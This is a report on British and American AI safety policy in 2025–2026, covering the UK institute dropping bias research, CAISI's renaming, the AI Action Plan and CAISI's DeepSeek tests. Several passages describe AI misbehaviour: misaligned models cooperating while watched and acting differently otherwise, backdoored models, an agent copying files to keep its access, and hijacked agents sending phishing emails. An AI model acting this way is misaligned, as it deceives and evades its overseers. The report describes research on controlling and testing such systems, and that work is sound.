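Britain and the US both moved away from research on bias in early 2025 and put the decision in writing. British ministers left the subject to other parts of government. The Trump administration kept the word "bias" but used it mainly to mean political slant that developers build into AI systems.

The UK government announced in a press release that the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In Munich the same day, Kyle said that the institute's scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", and ten days later he told Parliament that their work "doesn't centre on" these subjects. Kyle's two statements left room for some research on bias, because scientists can measure whether a model treats men and women differently without deciding what counts as discrimination, and they can study bias occasionally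 even if their work doesn't centre on it. But in his letter to Onwurah, Kyle returned to the strictest version and wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere.

### What the UK institute had done on bias

The institute had tested models for bias, though not often. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described two experiments among its early work for the Bletchley summit. In one, researchers repeated a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, which had shown that image generators reproduce stereotypes. They gave the same prompts to a newer and wider range of models and took the first 12 pictures from each. The pictures had improved, but the stereotypes persisted. Some models given the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

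In the other experiment, the researchers invented teenagers with various hobbies, personalities and favourite subjects, and had a language model act as a friend giving career advice. They then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers chose careers because they could measure the harm as a difference in earnings.

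The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, cautioned that its summit demonstrations were not robust evaluations. Still, in February 2024 it made societal impacts one of four areas for testing models before release, under Chris Summerfield and a team that included behavioural and social scientists. It was already planning to concentrate on psychological effects and on how AI affects people's beliefs. When it described its testing priorities that October, it gave the manipulation of beliefs as its example of a societal impact.

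Its work on disinformation came closest to the subject of free speech. Before Bletchley, researchers asked a language model to invent a social media persona for a simulated network, and judged the result convincing enough that a propagandist could use the model to produce thousands like it. They were testing what people could do with a model and did not have to decide which opinions it may express.

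Kyle was therefore partly right to tell Parliament that the new name reflected long-standing priorities. The exclusion ended a small line of research that had already lost ground to other subjects. Its greater effect was to stop the institute from returning to work on bias as it grew.

Research on how AI systems influence people continued. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published RealityTest, a benchmark for whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It covers text and speech in five languages, and the institute lists it under "Human Influence". The subject fits a security remit more easily than career advice does, because fraudsters can use chatbots that pretend to be people.

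### What became of the Fairness Innovation Challenge

Kyle named two places where his department, DSIT, was handling bias. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition that started in 2023 and ended in March 2025, within weeks of his letter. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the department spent just over £465,000 on four projects, less than half a percent of the £100 million that the government had initially put into the institute's predecessor. DSIT published the findings that December as a foundation for future work and did not announce another round of grants in its conclusions.

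The other was AI assurance, which generally means checking whether an AI system does what its maker claims. Kyle said this work would help the country adopt AI "safely and responsibly". But developers often do the checking themselves or pay another firm to do it, so assurance is a poor substitute for a public laboratory that chooses its own tests.

The four projects did produce results. A company called Coefficient Systems studied language models that rank job applications. Its team generated nearly identical CVs for four jobs, changed only the names, and asked each model to rank them 200 times per job. The nine models showed racial and gender bias, but the direction depended on the job. One model favoured black candidates and women for a human resources job, and Asian candidates and men for a senior software engineering job.

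Researchers at King's College London examined a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. Using more than 10,000 patient records, they found that the model performed worse for patients with short records, including younger people and emergency admissions. Women were also underrepresented in the training data. After the team redesigned the model, its performance was stable regardless of record length.

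In a project on fairness, the Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that classifies the tone of financial news, and found no significant disparity between texts about rich and poor regions of the world. DSIT nonetheless counted all four projects, including this one, as having found some bias. The researchers also noticed a security flaw. Adding a strongly positive statement or some large numbers to a text could change its classification, which would let someone mislead investors.

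### "Ideological bias" in the American consortium

The US institute worked with a consortium that grew to more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. In early March 2025, NIST sent the members an updated research agreement, as the magazine Wired first reported. According to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of members, and now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". This wording echoed Trump's January order.

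Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* described a broader instruction requiring scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. A university could continue its fairness research if "AI fairness" were only dropped from a list of desirable skills, but would find that research hard to justify within the consortium if its objectives could not mention the term. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their outside partners.

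Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any project stopped as a result. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. In May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and announced six task groups. One has "Bias Effects" in its name, but the subjects NIST listed for it are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack, not discrimination. NIST runs that task group with IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis.

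The amended agreement also limits what members may say about the consortium. In its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST gives them a single approved statement, about "innovative and secure" AI, and tells them to submit opinion articles for clearance. The statement includes a disclaimer that NIST endorses no products, so one purpose is evidently to stop companies from advertising membership as an endorsement. But a member who thought the consortium was neglecting fairness would have trouble saying so publicly.

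### The NIST framework and the "Woke AI" order

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan and told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST had to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change. In August 2026 the agency still described the revision as in progress.

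It is unclear how much such an edit would remove. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) includes fairness, with harmful biases managed, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The White House did not list fairness or bias among the references to delete, so an editor could keep that passage. But the framework also warns that AI can worsen "inequitable" outcomes, and an editor would have to decide whether this word refers to DEI.

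Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on the same day. It governs federal purchases of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* quoted him as saying Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

His main examples resembled the one Vance had used in Paris. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. These were failures of accuracy or even-handedness, and a fairness researcher would object to them too.

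Agencies may now buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the model does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

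Trump defined DEI in AI very broadly. The definition includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears in a model's output, discriminating by race or sex, and using concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism".

The practical rules are milder than this language. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal purchasing, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that OMB banned no particular model and mainly required sellers to explain how they build, train and modify theirs. The exceptions include national security systems and models under free,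 open-source licences. A seller who breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem may have to pay for removing the model. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and that May the Energy Department told its contracting officers how to apply the rules (*Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05*, 2026).

### Two different steps

The British government still treats discrimination by AI as a real problem. In December 2025, the same month OMB issued its rules, DSIT published evidence that language models sort job applicants by race and sex. Kyle's decision was about who should study such discrimination. A later minister could reverse it by returning the subject to the institute, without redefining anything.

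The American change is more fundamental because it affects what counts as a fault. Suppose a developer finds that its model prefers men for engineering jobs and retrains it until equally qualified men and women do equally well. Under Trump's definition, the developer has removed discrimination by sex, which is what the government wants. But someone could accuse the developer of manipulating the representation of the sexes, or of acting on a belief in unconscious bias. The order supports both readings, so a cautious company might decide not to look for the problem.

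This is a poor result even for people who worry mostly about "woke" AI. To show that a model favours black applicants over white ones, they would need an experiment like Coefficient's, with identical CVs under different names. In that experiment, one model favoured black candidates for one job. If fewer researchers measure fairness, there will be less evidence of bias in either direction.

### The case against the exclusion

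Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that national security is an essential duty of government and welcomed fast action on criminal misuse. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports at length his objection that people also need protection from harms that AI already causes. He cited the International AI Safety Report, which treats bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy as well established. Kyle had used the same report to justify studying loss of control. He was entitled to put the more extreme danger first, but the evidence for bias was stronger.

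Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact told The Independent that the decision was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would decide the matter in private. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, did not mention bias in her statement on the renaming, but her demand for testing independent of industry also applies to hiring or hospital software.

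Smith argued that bias in AI is a matter of science, and the King's College project supports her argument. The cardiac model failed some groups of patients because it handled records with little data badly, not because of ideology. Correcting the bias also improved its predictions for those patients. An agency that wants reliable AI has a reason to look for such failures, whatever it thinks of DEI.

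### The case for a narrower remit

Kyle's best argument was that the institute's staff are scientists, "not politicians". Measuring bias requires a definition of fairness, and reasonable definitions conflict. The Open University, which ran the fourth project, used two definitions to check software that warns tutors about struggling students. One, statistical parity, requires the software to flag the same share of students in each group. The other, equal opportunity, requires it to flag the same share of the students in each group who need help.

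Suppose 40 of 100 disabled students and 20 of 100 other students will fail without support. A perfect warning system flags exactly those 60 students. It meets equal opportunity, because it misses nobody in either group, but violates statistical parity, because it flags 40% of one group and 20% of the other. Someone has to decide which standard matters more, and a technical institute has no special authority to do so.

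Speech is harder still, because if a state laboratory graded chatbots on how they discuss immigration or abortion, companies might adjust the answers to please it. The British exclusion avoids this danger, but Trump's order does not, since officials must write ideological neutrality into contracts and therefore judge what is neutral.

A narrower scope may also protect the institute's standing. Few politicians of any party object to testing AI models for bioweapons risks. The institute also needs the cooperation of American companies, which want to sell to a government that treats "unconscious bias" as ideology.

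These arguments justify keeping the institute out of disputes about opinions. They are less convincing for experiments like the one on career advice, where the researchers reported how often a model gave each answer and left readers to judge whether the difference was fair. Parliament also defined unlawful discrimination in the Equality Act 2010, so scientists who measure it do not need to invent a standard.

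### Who would examine a hiring tool now?

Suppose a British retailer uses a language model to rank applicants for store manager, and the model ranks people with certain names lower. The AI Security Institute may have tested whether the underlying model can help hackers, but its remit no longer includes this kind of bias.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission can examine whether the ranking breaks the Equality Act, and the Information Commissioner's Office can examine how the retailer uses applicants' personal data. Both regulators advised the Fairness Innovation Challenge and say they are continuing their work on AI, but the Commission concentrates on areas where it sees the greatest risk, so it may never look at this retailer. The retailer or its supplier could run Fairground, the free testing kit that Coefficient's team built. A rejected applicant could complain, but would first have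 to suspect the software. The team also found that many commercial tools are too opaque for anyone to explain or challenge their decisions.

Regulators have an advantage over the institute because they can study the tool in use. Coefficient found that the bias changed from job to job, so a single test of the underlying model would not have shown whether this retailer's rankings were fair. But dozens of suppliers may build on the same model, and a public tester could warn all of them before the model's release. The institute has had no mandate to do so since February 2025.

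An American retailer would still have to obey civil rights law, but Trump's order would not apply to it, because the order does not cover private purchases. It would apply if a federal agency bought a language model to sort job applications. Agencies already use language models to deliver benefits and services, according to Lawfare. The order bans developers only from intentionally building in partisan judgements, and a model usually picks up a preference for certain names from its training data without anyone intending it. If the agency knew about the preference, it could invoke the order's principle of truth-seeking, which includes objectivity. But the seller could probably meet its duty to explain how it built the model without ever testing whether changing the names on CVs changed the results.

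## The US institute's change of name, June 2025

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Trump administration had already rewritten the research agreement of the institute's consortium in March, and the institute had lost its director and nearly lost much of its staff. Five days before the announcement, news had leaked of a planned name that still contained the word "safety".

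### From January to May

Trump's repeal of Biden's order on AI did not abolish the institute (Meyer, 2025). Its future depended largely on Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee to lead the Commerce Department, which housed it. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, Lutnick told senators he wanted a "light touch model in AI", MeriTalk reported. He said the department should issue standards and practices "like we did in cyber", and that the rest of the world should follow them.

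Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left a week later. She had held the post for a year and overseen the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Dastin of Reuters wrote that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump uncertain.

On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its programme to support American chip factories. The cuts would have "gutted" the institute. Most of its employees were on probation because the institute was new, and the government was dismissing probationary staff across its agencies. Axios (2025) could not establish whether officials were targeting the institute's work or the people who were easiest to fire. A former senior Commerce official warned that being "allergic"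 to the word "safety" would eventually leave the government knowing too little about the most powerful models.

The actual cuts were much smaller. Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, 42 of them from the chip programme, and that none were technical staff. The institute therefore kept the researchers it needed to test models.

On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported the planned name, citing two sources. A source who had seen an early draft of the press release said it gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. If that source was right, officials planned to keep most of the institute's work when the new name still included "safety", so the later removal of the word is weak evidence that the work changed.

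### Lutnick's statement and the founding remit

The US Department of Commerce announced the new remit in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The word "safety" appears there only in the institute's old name. Lutnick listed six tasks, several of which closely follow the Biden White House's national security memorandum of October 2024. The table compares the tasks with that memorandum and with the institute's strategic vision of May 2024.

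| Subject | Founding remit | Lutnick's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with AI companies | Government's main contact for voluntary testing | Industry's main contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Unclassified tests | Unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| System autonomy | Unclassified tests | Not mentioned | Dropped |
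| Discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression | Tests "as appropriate" | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Guidance on security | Yes | Yes, plus help with voluntary industry standards | Kept |
| Guidance on safety and trustworthiness; science of AI safety | Yes | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Work with defence, energy and intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors and foreign influence | No separate task | Evaluations and assessments | New |
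| Adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | No separate task | Assessments | New |
| Partnership with other countries' institutes | A global network for AI safety science | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Foreign regulation | No task | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules for American technology | New |
| International standards | Cooperation with allies | Ensure US "dominance" | New |

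The omissions did not formally cancel any of the institute's duties. A cabinet secretary cannot repeal a president's memorandum, and Biden's remained in force until June 2026. For another year, the institute still had to be able to assess system autonomy, meaning what a model can do without human direction. But its staff worked for Lutnick and had good reason to follow his list.

Some of the aims announced in June 2025 predated the change of name. The institute had chaired a task force with defence and intelligence agencies since November 2024, when Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, called AI innovation that was "safe, secure, and trustworthy" a national security imperative, according to NIST. She had also wanted to influence the rules for AI abroad. In the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she said that societies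 that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust" should write them. She planned to do this with allies, through a network of institutes, whereas Lutnick gave the centre the job of resisting foreign regulation, which could include those allies' rules. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* identified this as the new international element in a remit that otherwise still emphasised guidance and testing.

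### What "demonstrable" means for misalignment

Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not define "demonstrable". It could mean that someone has already observed the harm, or only that a tester can show that a model could contribute to it.

He almost certainly did not mean the first. The institute's biology tests in 2024 measured a model's abilities and did not involve anyone making a weapon, so biosecurity belongs on the list only if evidence of a dangerous ability is enough.

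Biden's memorandum listed "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy", and Lutnick repeated the first three in the same order and left out the fourth. The requirement that risks be demonstrable does not explain the omission, because a tester can give a model control of a computer and see whether it copies itself to another server, much as a tester can give it a hacking challenge. Lutnick introduced his list with "such as", so the centre could test autonomy without contradicting him.

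Misalignment is harder to fit in, because it concerns what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do. Researchers can demonstrate the milder forms, such as deceiving users, which Anthropic had already reported. The worst form, a system that permanently escapes human control, is a prediction, which its supporters infer from the milder forms and from theories about how training shapes a model's aims. If an institute waits until it can observe that outcome, its findings will come too late to prevent it.

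There is still a good case for Lutnick's criterion. The centre cannot compel companies to act, and a company is more likely to fix a flaw that testers can reproduce in front of its engineers than one inferred from a disputed forecast. Concentrating on such flaws also makes sense for a small institute. But these are mainly reasons to be strict about which findings to present to companies. The criterion is a poor guide to research, because someone had to suspect that models might deceive people, and design an experiment to find out, before anyone could demonstrate it.

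### Covert behaviour, but only in adversaries' systems

The task on adversaries' AI systems was the closest Lutnick came to addressing misalignment. The centre was to look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence, including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular trigger. For example, a foreign coding assistant might insert a flaw into software only when the user mentions an American defence contractor.

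A misaligned model could behave in much the same way without anyone having planned it. It might cooperate while its operators were watching and act differently once it had access to something that served its goals. In both cases testers have to find behaviour that appears only under unknown conditions, so methods for examining Chinese models should also be useful for American ones. Biden's memorandum had directed the institute to test whether frontier models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", without distinguishing between models by country.

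Lutnick left American systems open to some scrutiny. In the introduction to his list, the US Department of Commerce promised to identify "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad". That would cover a backdoor planted by a spy in an American model, and might cover an American model with unintended aims if officials were willing to call it a threat. But the only explicit instruction to look for covert behaviour concerned adversaries' products, where a hostile government could be responsible.

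### "Under the guise of national security"

Lutnick began his remarks in the statement by complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He went on, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In the next sentence, he promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

The institute had no power to impose standards, so it is unclear which ones he was abolishing. The accusation fits Biden's wider policy somewhat better, because Biden had used a defence law to impose a reporting duty on AI companies and had addressed discrimination in a national security memorandum.

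In a newsletter the next day, Carvao, a technology policy researcher at Harvard, called the wording "somewhat contradictory". The sentences are compatible if Lutnick meant that Biden had used national security as a pretext and that Lutnick himself would invoke it only for real threats. His list of tasks supports this reading. He made national security more central to the institute than it had been under Biden by leaving out civil rights and the general science of AI safety.

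### Standards and innovation, where Britain chose security

Most of the centre's testing concerned security, but Lutnick did not follow the British in calling it the AI Security Institute. He explained his choice at a gala in Washington on 3 June. AI safety was "sort of an opinion-based model", he said, according to The Georgetown Dish's *Washington Dresses Up for AI*, whereas "we're the standards department". He again cited the department's work on cybersecurity as the example to follow. The gala's host, Washington AI Network, quotes him in *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) describing the centre as a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards".

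The remark about opinion is partly true, because experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to escape human control, but the institute's published test results were measurements. Lutnick still talked about safety, and one of the questions he wanted the centre to answer for customers was "Is this a safe model?" He added that "we're not going to regulate it", as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported.

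The British name indicates what the institute is supposed to protect, whereas in the American name "standards" describes a method and "innovation" an economic goal that companies already pursue without a government laboratory. Peter Kyle explicitly excluded bias from the British remit but warned in Munich that losing control of AI would be catastrophic. Lutnick mentioned neither bias nor loss of control in his statement. The British AI Security Institute also still says that it helps companies improve the "safety and security" of their systems, a phrase missing from Lutnick's list.

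### A new name or a new purpose?

Several observers saw mostly continuity. FedScoop wrote that the name signalled a move away from "safety" and towards rapid development, but that the body's primary role seemed largely unchanged. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson wanted Congress to give the centre more money and authority, so he had a reason to stress how little had changed. NIST's own presentation was also low-key. A week after the announcement, NIST's acting director showed an advisory committee a slide that described the centre as industry's main contact and confirmed that it would stay within NIST (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*). The slide did not mention foreign regulation or dominance.

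Others thought the purpose had changed. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025), by a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, argued that the government was abandoning cooperation with universities, civil society and other countries in favour of industry and national security. It cited the phrase "industry's primary point of contact" as evidence, but Biden's memorandum had already given the institute almost the same role. Its stronger evidence was that Raimondo had promised to work with civil society, while Lutnick did not mention civil society.

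Oduro also described an earlier narrowing of the institute's focus, unrelated to Trump. At the November 2023 workshop where NIST began planning the institute, officials proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". She asked them to consider bias and discrimination in all the groups, but they did not, and the society group later became one on "Safety & Security".

Carvao became more critical within a month. On 4 June he considered the change a partly reassuring commitment to standards. He also noted that OpenAI had asked in March for a "reimagined" institute to serve as a single "front door" to the government. By July, Carvao (2025) described a pivot in the vision of AI governance from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

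The institute's work in the following months supports the first group on security testing. In September 2025 NIST reported that the centre and the British institute had together found security issues in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had made improvements as a result. Oduro and Carvao have the stronger case on the wider remit, since Lutnick left out the science of AI safety and added tasks in trade diplomacy. Carvao had also urged Congress to write the centre's mission into law and fund it permanently. Without such a law, the administration could change the institute's name and tasks again at will, and it chose another name in autumn 2026.

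## Safety provisions in the US AI Action Plan, July 2025

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Donald Trump had ordered in January. Three of his advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the introduction. They compared the race to develop AI with the space race, promised to cut regulation and urged the country to "Build, Baby, Build!" Most of the plan's hundred or so recommendations concern subjects such as data centres, exports and the use of AI at work. Others ask agencies to test models for dangerous capabilities, study how models work and stop terrorists from ordering dangerous DNA. The Biden administration had done much the same work in the name of AI safety.

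The last of the principles that apply to the whole plan is that the government must keep malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology, and must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The monitoring could cover misalignment, since an unforeseen risk need not involve a malicious actor, but most of the plan's recommendations are narrower.

### What the White House asked agencies to do

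The table lists the main safety and security provisions, based on the text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

| Subject | Main agencies | Task | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) | Start a research programme | Unpredictable AI is hard to use where "lives are at stake" |
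| "AI evaluations ecosystem" | NIST, CAISI, the Energy Department, NSF | Write guidance, improve measurement, build testbeds | Evaluations can show "reliability and performance in regulated industries" |
| Frontier models | CAISI, with agencies that know about weapons and hacking | Test models together with their developers | American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have |
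| Adversaries' AI | CAISI, with national security agencies | Look for backdoors, security flaws and foreign influence | American companies and infrastructure may depend on these systems |
| Biosecurity | Agencies that fund research; the White House science office | Enforce screening of DNA orders; help suppliers share data on suspicious customers | AI could open "new pathways for malicious actors" |
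| Secure-by-design AI | Defense Department, Director of National Intelligence | Refine existing frameworks; publish an assurance standard for intelligence agencies | Government systems need protection from "spurious or malicious inputs" |
| Incident response | NIST and CAISI; the cybersecurity agency CISA | Add AI to the standards and playbooks of response teams | Services must keep running "if systems fail" |

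The White House gave CAISI a role in more than a dozen recommendations, including several not in the table, such as protecting AI companies from spies and writing standards for secure data centres. It also added nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and explosives to Lutnick's list of risks, but did not restore system autonomy as a listed risk.

The White House asked for stricter biosecurity rules than Biden's. Under a 2024 framework, laboratories with federal funding had to buy custom-made DNA from suppliers that attested to checking each order for dangerous sequences and verifying the customer's identity. The new plan called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

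None of the provisions in the table came with a budget or a deadline.

### Misalignment without the word

In its passage on interpretability, control and robustness, the AI Action Plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It adds that engineers know in general how language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. A researcher worried about misalignment could have made the same point, but the White House wanted to solve the problem so that the US could use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security.

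Neither "misalignment" nor "loss of control" appears in the plan. "Alignment" does, but it refers to how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points, or to allies adopting American export controls. The nearest equivalent is "AI control", which the White House did not define. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee staff briefing for a January 2026 hearing, describes AI control as ensuring that AI systems remain under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China.

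The research provision was therefore broader than the testing provisions. If an AI agent copied files to preserve its own access to them, interpretability research might help explain why, and control research might help stop it. But CAISI had to test American models only for risks of cyberattacks, weapons and "novel security vulnerabilities". The instruction to look for hidden malicious behaviour applied only to adversaries' systems, as it had in Lutnick's statement.

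### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF turned the research provision into a programme called AI Forge, which they launched with CAISI on 1 June 2026. In January they had held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness. University teams were to work on these challenges using the companies' models and computing power.

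The resulting research guide, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), cites the plan's recommendation as its basis and uses the vocabulary the White House had avoided. It attributes many AI failures to "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralization", which closely match the two causes of misalignment Bengio and colleagues describe.

One of the control challenges is to build sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do. DARPA wants sandbox designers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy because its "learned goals diverge from operator intent". Checking every action in advance would be too slow, so researchers are to look for ways to require approval only for high-stakes actions and to monitor the rest afterwards. Another challenge is to design evaluations that probe for deception and still work when a model can tell it is being tested. DARPA also wants to lay the groundwork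 for "meaningful human control" over future, more capable systems.

The programme still has a military purpose. One robustness challenge concerns systems that keep learning from new data after deployment. Such a system can change after testers have approved it, and an attacker can corrupt it gradually through the data. DARPA asks researchers to reduce these risks but holds that the operational benefits outweigh them. A safety institute might first have asked whether anyone should deploy such systems in weapons or intelligence work.

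*AI Forge* reached some people who had worked on AI safety before the government's vocabulary shifted from safety to security. Its call for universities to take part, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many of them discuss their research. Only American universities, including military service academies, could respond, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* (2026). The programme expected them to share the intellectual property from their work with other participants, preferably under open-source licences, which matters because outsiders cannot check a method for controlling AI if it stays secret.

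But research was slow to begin. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website of the programme's research forum, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. By November the forum had a second set of challenges, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. There were now nine, including a new group on assurance, meaning evidence that a system can still be trusted as conditions change. One of the control challenges was autonomous research and development. This could include AI systems that help build other AI systems, which Biden's officials had listed as a danger but Lutnick had not.

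### What happened to the other provisions

The most detailed account of the plan's first year is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which counts 103 recommendations. By 27 August 2026, agencies had completed seven, at least on paper, partly implemented 54, and were working on nine more. The Wilson Center could not verify the remaining 33 from public evidence. Some of these may have been dropped, since the report has no separate category for abandoned recommendations, and others may have gone ahead in secret.

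Of the safety provisions, the one on evaluations produced the most visible results. NSF funded testbeds for AI in wireless communications, transport, disaster planning and farming, and NIST began setting up a closed testbed for researchers. These projects mainly help test whether AI works reliably in practice. CAISI also published a series of tests of Chinese models. The Wilson Center could not tell from public records whether agencies used those results when they bought AI or protected infrastructure.

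CAISI also worked with American developers on security. In September 2025, it said that the plan had given it the task of protecting them from hackers and disloyal employees, but that it had been helping them with this "for the last year" (CAISI, 2025). The work had therefore begun under Biden, when the centre was still called a safety institute. CAISI also continued to test American models, under agreements it later renegotiated with the companies.

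NIST produced a first draft of guidance for protecting AI data centres. In a memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump told agencies to draw up a roadmap for high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies. These were early steps, since a draft standard does not by itself prevent the theft of model weights.

The plan's biosecurity provisions fared worse. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide screening rule with the enforcement the White House had asked for, and no system for DNA suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers. The 2024 framework, which relies on attestation, still applied. The House Science Committee had approved a bill on technical standards for screening in both 2024 and 2025, so a lack of interest in Congress hardly explains the delay.

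### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

In one section of the plan, the White House told NIST to cut several subjects from its risk framework and told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

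According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model did about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 at 35% lower cost.

CAISI tested agent hijacking, or prompt injection against AI agents. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

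CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers echoing the Communist Party as the US models did. This meant that a government laboratory was grading chatbots on political statements, which Republicans had feared when Biden founded the institute, though hidden propaganda in a widely used model is a reasonable concern. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

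Lutnick presented the first evaluation as a victory, saying "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His approval does not make the measurements less accurate, but the choice of what to measure suited him. CAISI compared DeepSeek with American competitors on cost and popularity, which have little to do with safety.

### How far behind was DeepSeek in 2026?

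CAISI published its second DeepSeek evaluation on 1 May 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table gives one result from each field.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
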